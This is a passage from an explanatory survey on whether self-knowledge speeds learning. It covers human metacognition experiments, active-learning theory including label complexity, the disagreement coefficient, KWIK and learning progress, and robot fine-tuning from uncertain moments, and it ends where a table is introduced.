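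Kornell and Metcalfe's 2006 experiments support the rule for choosing. When participants had to pick among items they didn't know, they picked the easiest, and this helped them learn more. The rule for persisting has weaker support. When researchers asked students to estimate their own improvement after each round of study, the estimates had no significant correlation with actual improvement, and in some cases the correlation was negative. People may therefore decide when to stop based on an unreliable feeling of progress.

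### What happens when monitoring improves

The experiment by Thiede and colleagues comes closest to a full test, because it tried to improve people's monitoring and then measured the effect on a later test. They randomly assigned 66 university students to three groups. Everyone read six encyclopedia texts of about 1,100 to 1,600 words, on subjects such as intelligence tests and Norse settlements. One group wrote five keywords for each text right after reading it, another wrote keywords only after reading all six texts, and the third wrote none. The students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test on it. They were told only their total score, so they couldn't tell from it which texts had gone badly. They then chose which texts to reread and took a longer test, half of which consisted of new questions.

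The delay was supposed to make the keywords informative. Right after reading, a student can produce keywords even for a text she has barely understood, because the words are still fresh. Later, she has to rely on what she remembers, and she notices if little comes to mind.

Thiede and colleagues measured accuracy with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of texts on which a student's ratings and scores both differ. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the higher-rated text also has the higher score, and $D$ the number in which it has the lower score, then

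$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A gamma of 1 means the ratings rank the texts perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Gamma therefore measures discrimination, not calibration. People usually rank texts poorly. Reviews put the average gamma at about 0.27, which means the text someone rates higher is the one they understood better only about 64% of the time.

The students who wrote delayed keywords judged their own understanding much more accurately than the others. They also more consistently chose to reread the texts they thought they had understood poorly. The gamma correlation between a text's rating and the choice to reread it was −0.79 for them and about −0.35 in the other groups. All three groups reread about the same number of texts and had scored about equally on the first test. On the second test, the delayed-keyword group averaged about 68%, compared with 52% for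 students who wrote keywords immediately and 56% for those who wrote none. Those leads are roughly 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations.

| Group | Texts the students reread: first test | Second test | Texts they did not reread: first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | 27% | 71% | 78% | 67% |
| Immediate keywords | 43% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| No keywords | 44% | 57% | 55% | 60% |

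The delayed-keyword students were much better at choosing which texts to reread. On the first test, they had scored 27% on the texts they chose and 78% on the rest, while the immediate-keyword students had scored almost the same on both.

Better choices can't explain the whole result, though. On the texts they reread, the delayed-keyword students started lowest and finished highest. If rereading had worked equally well for everyone, they wouldn't obviously have overtaken students who started 16 points ahead. Perhaps trying to recall the keywords showed them what to look for *within* each text, or made rereading more effective in some other way. If their scores on the reread texts had ended at 57%, like those of the no-keyword group, their overall average would have been around 63%, and their lead over that group about 7 points instead of 12. The experiment is good evidence that delayed keywords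 improve learning, and decent evidence that better choice is part of the reason, but choice probably accounts for less than the full 12-point lead.

Each group also had only 22 students, and small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Later attempts to extend the result have had mixed success. In one experiment, 75 undergraduates wrote summaries instead of keywords, and test scores did not differ detectably between the groups. In another pair of experiments, accurate monitoring did influence test performance, but the results did not support the full causal chain that the researchers had proposed.

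In *Overconfidence produces underachievement* (2012), John Dunlosky and Katherine Rawson studied whether students who misjudge their own knowledge learn less. College students practised recalling definitions of technical terms and judged whether each attempt was correct. These judgements determined when practice on a term could end, so a student who accepted wrong answers stopped too soon. In the first study, which was correlational, the more overconfident students remembered less later. In the second, Dunlosky and Rawson manipulated the accuracy of the judgements by giving some students the main ideas of each definition to compare their answers with. Those students judged their answers more accurately and retained more. Differences in effort or in the number of practice trials did not explain the link between accurate judgement and retention.

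The aid in the second study improved students' self-assessment by giving them better external evidence about their answers. A preregistered experiment, *Learners' Ability to Decide What Not to Study* (2017), had a similar effect just by changing the question. After trying to recall a word, some participants rated their confidence in that attempt, while others predicted their future recall. Those who rated their attempt chose more accurately which items needed restudy. Both groups could draw on the attempt, but predicting future recall seems to have made people rely on it less.

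### Confidence as a substitute for feedback

In all these experiments, people used their judgements to choose what to study. A more ambitious idea is that confidence itself can serve as the teaching signal when learners aren't told whether their answers were right.

Matthias Guggenmos and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*. Participants practised a difficult visual judgement and rated their confidence without ever finding out if they were right, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In the researchers' model, people learn from the difference between the confidence they feel on a trial, $c_t$, and the confidence they have come to expect, $\bar{c}_t$:

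$$\delta_t = c_t - \bar{c}_t, \qquad \bar{c}_{t+1} = \bar{c}_t + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly expectations change. If someone expects to be 60% confident and finds herself 80% confident, $\delta_t$ is +0.2, and the model strengthens the way of looking that led to that decision. Activity in brain areas that normally respond to reward tracked this signal, and people in whom it did so more closely improved more. This correlation between individuals fits the idea that people learn from their own confidence, but doesn't prove it.

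Marine Hainguerlot and colleagues (2018) tested a prediction of the same idea in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*. Sixty-five participants made perceptual decisions after seeing cues that helped to predict the right answer. Nobody told them what the cues meant or whether their decisions were right. In principle, they could learn what the cues meant from their own answers if they gave more weight to the answers they had good reason to trust. Participants whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones in one session learned more about the cues in another. Measuring the two abilities in separate sessions makes it less likely that the task itself produced the link, but a third trait, such as attentiveness, could still explain both.

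A small calculation shows why discrimination would help. Suppose a learner is right 70% of the time, and feels confident on 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. If she learns only from answers that she is confident about, then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = 87.5\%$$

of her lessons are correct. If confidence were equally common on right and wrong answers, the figure would stay at 70%.

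Human confidence may not depend directly on whether an answer is correct. Proust describes evidence that it depends on self-consistency, or how reliably a person would give the same answer again. Among people with the same background knowledge, a confident answer predicts what the majority will say, even when the majority is wrong. A learner with a stable misconception would therefore feel confident in it and strengthen it with each repetition. So confidence can replace feedback only where consistent answers are usually right.

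Outside feedback seems to correct confident errors especially well. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in their answers, and then showed them the correct answers. On a retest, people were more likely to have corrected errors made with high confidence than errors made with low confidence. This hypercorrection effect is surprising because one might expect firmly held beliefs to be harder to change.

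A common explanation for why people correct confident errors more readily (hypercorrection) is that they pay more attention when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. On this account, learners use their confidence to gauge how much to change. But people also tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, where the correct answer is easier to absorb, so confidence may partly reflect background knowledge. The correction can also fade. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2011) found that hypercorrection lasted a week, but people who had forgotten the right answer tended to go back to their confident errors.

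Learners can also ask for help before they make a mistake. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (2016), Louise Goupil and colleagues hid a toy while 20-month-olds watched. After a delay, the infants pointed to where they wanted to look. One group could ask a caregiver for help, and the other had to decide alone. The infants who could ask made fewer errors, and they asked mostly on difficult trials.

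The comparison between the groups shows that well-timed requests improve performance, but the experiment did not test whether the infants remembered better or learned more afterwards. Its interpretation is also disputed, as Proust reports that some philosophers explain this kind of behaviour as simple reward learning. On this account, an infant has often got what she wanted after hesitating and looking at a parent, so some effect of uncertainty can trigger the habit without her assessing her own memory.

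### How people misjudge their learning

People can't directly observe what they know. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson et al., 2019) points out that learners often can't observe their own performance during study, so they rely on how well they *feel* they are learning. They infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar something looks or how easily an answer comes to mind. These cues often help, but they fail in predictable ways.

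One is fluency, the ease with which someone takes in or produces information. Fluent answers are often right, so the feeling of ease is useful on average. But anything that makes material easier to process can raise confidence without improving memory, as the loud words did. Proust adds that hurried reasoning produces the same illusion, because people overlook the parts of a problem that would have slowed them down.

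Foresight bias, which Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork described in 2005, has a different source. People judge their learning while they can see the answer, and fail to imagine the test, when they won't see it. The words in the pair *fire – blaze* seem so closely related when shown together that forgetting the second looks unlikely, but a person shown only *fire* may think of smoke, heat or wood. This helps to explain why judgements improve after a delay, when the learner has to retrieve the answer from memory.

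Some of the most effective ways to study, such as testing oneself, are hard work. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues find that learners tend to read this effort as a sign that they are learning poorly, and then choose an easier and less effective method. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude more generally that people often have a faulty mental model of how they learn, which leads them to misjudge and mismanage their learning. An unaided learner's self-assessment can therefore lead her away from the practice that would help most, and she may do better by following a fixed timetable regardless of how studying feels.

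Steyvers and Peters note that feedback and encouragement to reflect can reduce people's miscalibration. But even good judgements don't always change what people do. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (2026) gives the example of a learner who thinks she will probably forget 40 of 60 items. Predicting this doesn't commit her to any work, but choosing all 40 for restudy does. She may choose fewer to save effort, or because she underestimates how much another round would help. People also seem to use simpler rules when they choose what to restudy than when they judge their memory, so their choices don't reflect everything they know about it.

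Asking people to judge their learning can also change it. *Making Judgments of Learning Either Enhances or Impairs Memory* reports 17 experiments, all of which found that making judgements widened the gap in memory between related and unrelated word pairs. *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* extends this to study decisions. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, say that the mechanisms behind such effects remain poorly understood. An experiment that compares people who rate their knowledge with people who don't may therefore measure the effect of being asked. The study by Thiede and colleagues avoids this particular problem because all three groups gave ratings.

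### What would have to be true of another kind of learner

The evidence from people supports the claim that self-knowledge helps learning, under conditions that the experiments make fairly clear. It doesn't show that efficient learning requires self-knowledge, and Atkinson's vocabulary lessons suggest that an outside record of a learner's answers can guide study better than the learner's own judgment.

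Whether the benefit carries over to a machine depends on how the studies were designed. The participants who gained from better monitoring could decide what to study next. A language model that trains on a fixed stream of text is like Begg's participants, and more accurate confidence wouldn't help it unless something acted on that confidence. The students' judgements also had to rank their gaps correctly before they saw detailed results. An AI system would need confidence that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't in the material it is about to learn, which may be the material it is least able to judge.

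Students also had to be able to fill the gaps. Rereading an encyclopedia article takes a few minutes and usually works, so it made sense for them to go back to the texts they had understood worst. With harder material and less time, the region of proximal learning is the better guide. A learner then needs to estimate its own progress, which people do badly. The encyclopedia was also reliable, so none of the students had to wonder whether it was wrong.

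The largest difference between people and neural networks may be how restudying one thing affects the rest of what they know. Rereading an article about Norse settlements doesn't make a student forget naval warfare, and these experiments lasted between an hour and about a week, so they hardly tested whether older abilities survive. A neural network at risk of catastrophic forgetting would have to choose its lessons by what they might erase as well as what they would add, and the human experiments offer little guidance on how to do that.

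## How much can a learner save, in theory, by choosing what to ask?

In the human experiments, choosing better what to study raised test scores by a few points, though other influences were hard to rule out. For simple artificial learners, theorists can calculate the gain. They compare *passive learning*, in which the learner gets labels (correct answers) for randomly drawn examples, with *active learning*, in which it sees many unlabelled examples and chooses which to have labelled. The usual measure is label complexity, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of labels the learner requests. This count leaves out the computation used to choose examples, so a learner can save labels without saving effort overall.

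### Finding a threshold

Suppose a potter wants a program to predict whether a glaze will crack in the kiln. The glaze cracks above a certain temperature and survives below it, and each label requires one firing. On a temperature scale from 0 to 1, the true threshold is 0.637, and we assume that future firings will be spread evenly over the scale. The program should estimate the threshold to within about 0.001, so that it misjudges about one firing in a thousand.

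An active learner fires the first pot at 0.5. It survives, so the threshold is higher. The second pot cracks at 0.75 and the third survives at 0.625, so the threshold lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each firing halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after ten firings that range is $1/2^{10}$ wide, or just under 0.001.

A passive learner fires its pots at random temperatures. After $n$ firings, its region of doubt is on average about $2/n$ wide, or about 0.002 after 1,000 firings. Once the region is 0.01 wide, the learner could have predicted the results of 99 out of 100 random firings. Only about 14 of the 1,000 firings fall inside the region of doubt at the time, and the rest teach the learner nothing.

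*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) uses an abstract form of this problem as the model case of an exponential saving in labels. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, a passive learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, while an active learner needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million labels compared with about 20.

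The learner can get most of this saving without finding the best question. It could pick temperatures at random and skip the firing whenever it can already predict the result. After about 14 firings, it would know as much as the passive learner does after 1,000. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) credits this rule, which is to ask only where the surviving hypotheses disagree, to a 1994 algorithm by David Cohn and colleagues. Picking the best question each time would only reduce the number of firings from 14 to 10.

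The threshold problem also has a lower bound for strategies that ignore the learner's state. Suppose an engineer chooses all $n$ temperatures in advance. These temperatures divide the scale into $n+1$ gaps, at least one of which is $1/(n+1)$ or wider. If the threshold lies in that gap, even a guess at its midpoint can be off by half its width. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001, she needs 499 firings, however she spaces them, while the learner that halves the range of possible thresholds with each firing needs nine. Efficiency in this problem therefore requires keeping track of what the learner knows, but the learner doesn't have to do it. An assistant with a notebook could record the results and run the same search, much as Atkinson's computer did for students of German.

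The saving also depends on searching the right region. If the learner misrecords the third result and believes the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.625, it will fire only inside that range. Every pot will survive, so the learner will settle on 0.625, with twelve times the intended error and no result to contradict it. Passive learning wastes most of its labels, but some of those labels would eventually expose the mistake, because about one random firing in 80 falls between 0.625 and 0.637.

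### Where the saving disappears

Now suppose the glaze cracks only within a band of temperatures, 0.001 wide, somewhere on the scale. There are about 1,000 places where the band could be. A firing that misses it rules out only one of them, so the learner needs about 500 firings on average to find it. Dasgupta proves that, for some targets, any active learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, the same order as passive learning, no matter how many unlabelled examples are available.

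The learner here knows exactly which places it has ruled out, but that doesn't help much because every remaining question is equally poor. The argument for metacognition in AI assumes that a learner that knows its gaps can choose examples to fill them. In this problem, the learner has no such examples to choose from until it gets lucky once.

If the band is wide, the learner can again save many firings. A band that covers a tenth of the scale takes about ten random firings to hit, and then the learner can find each edge by halving, for a total of roughly 30 firings. The same program may save almost all of the firings or almost none on the same kind of problem, depending on the band's width, which it can't know beforehand.

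A single counterexample can also save a learner many questions. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) considers learners that can propose a set of hypotheses and receive an example that refutes them. For intervals like the glaze's band, this can take exponentially fewer queries than asking for labels alone. The learner proposes that the glaze never cracks, someone shows it a cracked pot, and about 20 more firings locate the band's edges. This suggests that a user who reports a deployed system's failure may provide information that hundreds of the system's own questions would have missed.

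Dasgupta gives another case, in which good questions exist but are rare. Most of the examples lie on a circle, and the learner has to find a straight boundary that cuts off a thin slice of it. A tiny fraction of the examples lie on a second circle, which every candidate boundary cuts in half. Labels on the second circle show roughly where the boundary runs, which tells the learner where to look for the slice. The number of labels needed falls back to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But if one example in a million comes from the second circle, the learner has to look through about a million unlabelled examples to find one.

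Dasgupta sums up these cases with a number called the splitting index, $\rho$. A good question is one where either answer eliminates at least one hypothesis from a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining pairs that differ enough to matter. The learner needs at least about $1/\rho$ labels, and about $d/\rho$ are enough, where $d$ measures how rich the set of hypotheses is. The index is 1/2 for the threshold and only about $\varepsilon$ for the narrow band. Dasgupta calls the algorithm used for the upper limit "hopelessly intractable", and it serves only to prove that such a learner is possible.

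### The disagreement coefficient

The more widely used measure is the disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007. It applies to the simple rule of asking wherever the surviving hypotheses disagree:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}$$

Here $h^*$ is the true rule, and $B(h^*, r)$ contains every hypothesis that differs from it on at most a fraction $r$ of examples. $\mathrm{DIS}$ is the set of examples on which at least two of those hypotheses disagree. The ratio compares the fraction of examples still in dispute with how wrong the surviving hypotheses can be, and $\theta$ is its largest value over all $r$ above $\varepsilon$. *Activized Learning* (2011) informally describes $\theta$ as the rate at which the region of disagreement shrinks as the learner approaches the true rule.

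For the glaze with a threshold, the hypotheses in $B(h^*, r)$ have thresholds between $0.637 - r$ and $0.637 + r$. They disagree only in that range, which is $2r$ wide, so $\theta = 2$. If the candidate rules are instead bands and the glaze never cracks, a band of width $r$ anywhere on the scale is wrong about only a fraction $r$ of firings, so all such bands belong to $B(h^*, r)$. Together they cover the whole scale, so the ratio is $1/r$ and $\theta = 1/\varepsilon$, or 1,000 in the example. If the true band covers a tenth of the scale, $\theta$ is 10.

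To see how $\theta$ affects the number of labels, suppose the learner has got its error down to $r$. The disputed region covers at most $\theta r$ of the examples, so a surviving hypothesis can be wrong on a fraction of about $1/\theta$ of that region. Halving this error takes on the order of $d\theta$ labels from the disputed region, and the learner has to halve it about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ times. Without label noise the total is therefore on the order of

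$$d \, \theta \, \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

the figure that *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) gives, up to logarithmic factors. Since $\theta$ can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$, the formula promises a saving only when someone can show that $\theta$ is much smaller than that. This is often difficult, because it depends both on the hypotheses and on how the examples are distributed.

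Small changes in the problem can determine how many labels active learning saves. Dasgupta cites a result for data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. If the boundary is flat and passes through the centre, active learning needs on the order of $d \log(d/\varepsilon)$ labels, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ for passive learning. If the boundary doesn't have to pass through the centre, the slice problem appears even in two dimensions. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) find something similar for decision trees, which classify an example through a series of tests on its features. Active learning needs very few labels if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data have a regular, grid-like structure. When they relax these assumptions, the exponential saving disappears.

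### When the labels are noisy

All these calculations assume correct labels. Suppose instead that each firing has a one in ten chance of giving the wrong result, independently of the others. The learner can then fire nine pots at each temperature it tests and take the majority result, which will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. It now needs about 90 firings to find the threshold with 99% reliability, so it keeps most of its saving.

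Noise near the threshold hurts an active learner more. Results often vary in borderline cases, and those are the cases an active learner asks about. If pots fired very close to the threshold behave as the true rule predicts only 50.1% of the time, the learner needs hundreds of thousands of firings to tell which side of the threshold they are on.

Theorists also study *agnostic* learning, which makes no assumption about where the noise comes from. The first active learning algorithm for this setting was A², by Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford. They showed that it could keep the exponential saving for thresholds and some other problems, but the saving can't hold at every level of noise. Let $\nu$ be the error rate of the best available hypothesis, and let $\varepsilon$ now be how close to that rate the learner must get. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that some problems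 require any active learner to request on the order of $(\nu/\varepsilon)^2$ labels. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants. Passive learning needs on the order of $\nu/\varepsilon^2$, or 100,000. Active learning then saves a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred without noise.

It was long unclear whether every kind of problem offers even this much, because earlier analyses included an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, that could cancel the gain. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes that factor from the leading term of the label count, which dominates when the required accuracy is fine compared with the noise. Hanneke shows that this term is always smaller than its passive counterpart by a factor proportional to $\nu$. So when labels are noisy, choosing what to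 ask helps in every class of problems, but it improves a constant rather than giving an exponential saving.

A learner can also regain the exponential saving if it is allowed to decline to classify some examples. The algorithm in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) declines only when the true label is close to a coin flip. This keeps the learner from seeking out noise, but requires it to recognize which examples are that uncertain.

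### Asking where the models disagree

The two coins at the start of this survey of the claim showed why low confidence alone can't do this. A learner needs a score that is high when an answer would teach it something and low when the outcome is merely random. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a practical one. Suppose the learner keeps $M$ models that all fit its data so far, and model $m$ gives probability $p_m$ to the answer "yes". The score for a question is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

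$$\text{score} = h\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, or how much the learner should expect to learn from the answer about which model is right. It is the epistemic part of the learner's total uncertainty.

| Question | Models' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Score in bits |
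|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next flip of a fair coin | All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| An unknown fact | One 0.99, one 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| A fact most models agree on | Four 0.99, one 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

The coin and the unknown fact both look like 50/50, but only the answer about the fact can favour one model over another. The last question in the table is also well worth asking, even though its average prediction of about 79% makes it look less uncertain than the coin. A learner that always asked where its confidence was lowest would choose the coin over that question.

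A related method, maximum entropy sampling, keeps only the first term. This is harmless when every question is equally noisy, but Houlsby and colleagues report that in classification the method can repeatedly query points close to the decision boundary or in very noisy regions.

This version also reduces computation. Measuring directly how much each possible answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty about its parameters requires updating the model for every candidate question and every possible answer. The two entropies above concern only the answer, so the learner can score all the questions with its current models. It still picks questions greedily, one at a time. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, but greedy selection can come close.

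A single neural network is only one model, so to get $M$ models, developers can train several networks, or switch off random parts of one network and treat each version as a model. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) estimate the same quantity for robots from the disagreement among a small group of networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. With any of these approximations, if all the models have learned the same falsehood, they agree, the score is near zero, and the learner won't ask.

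Researchers also disagree about what the learner should try to learn. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) objects that the score rewards information about a model's parameters, whether or not that information improves the predictions anyone needs. A household robot could gain nearly a bit by asking about a kind of parachute it will never have to fold. To avoid this, it would have to consider which situations it is likely to meet, and the score doesn't include that. Houlsby and colleagues consider this omission an advantage, since a developer may not know the future tasks or may want a model that does well on many. A continual learner can't list its future tasks, but the ones it has met so far are presumably some guide to them.

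### Saying "I don't know"

Active learning usually ends with a finished model. A system that learns while it works also has to decide, each time, whether it knows enough to act. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turns this into a formal requirement called KWIK.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses $H$ that includes the truth, and an adversary chooses the questions. The learner must answer each question or say "I don't know". The run fails if any answer is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the probability of failure may be at most $\delta$. After saying "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. The number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, however long the run continues.

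The guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the questions, so it doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. This suits a deployed learner, whose own actions affect what it encounters next.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has a group of regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from who is there whether a fight will break out, without knowing who the two are. With ten customers there are $10 \times 9 = 90$ possible pairs. Each evening, the learner checks what every remaining pair implies and makes a prediction if they all agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", sees what happens, and rules out the pairs that were wrong. Since the pairs disagreed, this rules out at least one, so the learner can say "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that only memorized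 the outcome for each group might have to say it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times.

Randomness doesn't stop a KWIK learner from finishing. To predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, it needs at most

$$B(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations. For an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% reliability, that is 185 flips. After that it stops asking, even though it still can't predict the next flip, because it knows the only thing there is to know about the coin.

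Li and colleagues developed the framework to explain why certain exploration algorithms work. In their example, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and can take any of three paths, whose costs depend on unknown weights. On its first trip it takes the middle path, which costs 13. A natural estimate of the weights fits everything the agent has seen and predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other paths, so it stays on the middle path forever, even though the top path costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from the ones it has observed. These show that the bottom path is worse than the middle one but leave part of the top path's cost undetermined. The learner provisionally treats that unknown part as zero, tries the top path, and finds that it is the best.

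An agent that sometimes took a random path would have found it too, so this example doesn't show that exploration needs self-knowledge. But in larger problems, random exploration can take far too long. In a maze with 20 forks in a row, where one wrong turn sends the agent back to the start, a random walker gets through about once in a million attempts. Working through a fixed list of routes may take just as many. An agent that records which turns it has tried, and heads for the untried ones, needs at most 21. Rmax, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2002, generalizes this idea. It marks each situation as known or unknown, directs the agent towards the unknown ones, and limits how long the agent can behave much worse than the best policy.

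However, a learner that must never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a dish is safe only if it meets every condition on a hidden list, drawn from $n$ possible conditions. A learner that may guess can say "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most $n+1$ mistakes. Each mistake involves a safe dish, which shows that any condition the dish failed to meet isn't on the list. A KWIK learner can't guess, so it must also say "I don't know" about the many unsafe dishes from which it learns very little. Li and colleagues put the number of times it must do so on the order of $2^{n/2}$. With 40 conditions, that is about a million times, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses.

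How sure a learner should be before it answers therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for an "I don't know". A robot that handles medicines might reasonably approach that standard, but one that arranges cushions should guess and let its owner correct it.

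The guarantee also assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, Li and colleagues still require the learner to stop saying "I don't know" at some point, but they no longer require its answers to be accurate. If a third customer was really causing the fights in the bar, the learner could rule out pair after pair and, for a while, answer confidently from the pairs that were left. Li and colleagues leave this as an open problem, which is serious for systems that work outside a simulation because people seldom know whether their hypotheses include the truth.

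### Learning progress

KWIK and the mutual-information score both need a set of hypotheses, or at least several models. A cruder approach only needs a record of past errors. *Learning progress* is the rate at which a learner's performance on a task is improving:

$$\text{learning progress} = \text{average error a while ago} - \text{average error now}$$

A learner that follows this criterion practises whatever it is getting better at. Suppose a robot tries to predict what will happen when it flips a light switch, opens a drawer, or watches static on a television. Its error has stayed at 2% on the switch, fallen from 50% to 40% on the drawer, and stayed at 90% on the static. Learning progress is zero for the switch and the static, so the robot goes to the drawer and moves on once it has mastered it. If it sought out its largest errors instead, it would watch the static forever, which researchers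 call the noisy-TV problem.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was among the first to build such curiosity into machines. One of his rules from 1991, which *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) quotes, gives no reward for a perfect prediction, a high reward for a small error, and a low reward for a large one. This steers the learner away from static, but it ignores whether the error is falling. A slightly faulty sensor, whose readings are always a little off, would keep earning a high reward forever. Rewarding the fall in prediction error solves this, and *Intrinsic Motivation and Mental Replay enable Efficient Online Adaptation* (2018) traces that idea to more than two decades of theoretical work. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used the same principle in the 2000s to let robots choose what to practise.

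In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) apply it to agents that learn from images. One network predicts what the agent will see next, and another predicts how wrong the first network used to be in that situation. The reward is this expected past error minus the present error. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information, and otherwise at least proportional to the gain. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the proof doesn't establish that, because a large reward could still accompany a small gain.

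Their tests suggest that making an agent robust to noise can reduce how much it explores when there is no noise. In a simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, their agent explored 77% of the possible states without noise, less than four of the six rival methods, the best of which reached 91%. When one of the available actions produced random observations, their agent explored 67%, the most of any method, and its coverage dropped much less than its rivals' did. One rival fell from 91% to 13%. Their agent's lead over the second-best method, which explored 61%, is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

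Learning progress can also be measured only after the learner has practised a task. A skill that takes long practice to show any improvement will at first look unlearnable, like static. If scores are noisy, the learner may need many attempts to distinguish slow progress from none. The mutual-information score can rate a question before anyone asks it, but only if the models' disagreement reflects what the learner doesn't know.

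A continual learner can use progress, unlike the other criteria, to detect forgetting. In the threshold problem and in KWIK, the learner never forgets what it learned from earlier labels, so it has no reason to revisit old material. When a neural network forgets one task while it trains on another, its progress on the first becomes negative. If the learner responds to large changes in either direction, it will return to skills it is losing as well as those it is gaining. But it has to keep testing its old skills to notice the loss, and those tests reduce the saving.

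## Do AI systems learn faster when they train on what they are unsure of?

Robots are a good test of whether the theoretical savings occur in practice, because a person usually has to steer the robot through each demonstration. Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Developers train a VLA on a large collection of demonstrations and then fine-tune it for a particular robot or set of tasks. To fine-tune it, they usually measure which tasks go badly and record additional full demonstrations of them.

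### Demonstrations from uncertain moments

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, tested an alternative in which demonstrations begin where the robot becomes unsure. They started with a VLA that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten long household tasks in simulation, and chose five tasks with low success rates. While the robot worked on these, a detector called INSIGHT flagged moments when it probably needed help. Karli and Fitzgerald reset the simulator to the first flagged moment of each attempt and recorded an expert finishing the task from there. For comparison, they recorded the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the beginning. They trained one copy of the VLA on each set, mixed with all the old training data.

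The copy trained on uncertain moments succeeded in 72.4% of attempts, and the copy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 60.2%. The second copy learned almost nothing from them (301 successes in 500 attempts, up from 299), presumably because the model had already seen many like them.

In this experiment, a separate model called INSIGHT detected when the robot needed help. It had learned to do this from labelled robot runs, using the probabilities the VLA assigned to possible movements. So the VLA supplied the uncertainty signal but didn't interpret it.

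The comparison also changed two things at once. One group of demonstrations started when the robot was uncertain, but also in the middle of a task, in situations the robot had got itself into. Demonstrations from such situations are known to help robots that drift away from what their training covered, and an earlier method, DAgger, relies on them. A third group that started at random moments in the robot's own attempts would have helped separate the two effects. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 12-point lead is due to the detector.

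The lead also depended on the common range to which developers rescale sensor readings and movements before training. In the main experiment, Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated this range to include the new data. When they kept the old range, the model that learned from uncertain moments reached 61.6% and the other model 60.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They suggest that the old range stabilizes the model but limits how much it can learn from the new demonstrations. With the recalculated range, a second version of INSIGHT, which had learned only from whether whole attempts succeeded, gave a result similar to the main experiment's, 70.8% against 61.6%. The significance tests compare numbers of successful attempts, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

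Asking for a demonstration only at the first sign of doubt seems to be enough. Karli and Fitzgerald also tried collecting demonstrations from every flagged moment in an attempt, which took more demonstrations and gave 68.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the 72.4% for asking only at the first. One expert correction from the point where an attempt starts to go wrong also covers the rest of the task.

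### What the new lessons erased

The same experiments show that even well-chosen training data can badly damage a system's performance. The table gives success rates after different kinds of training, separately for the five tasks with new demonstrations and the five without.

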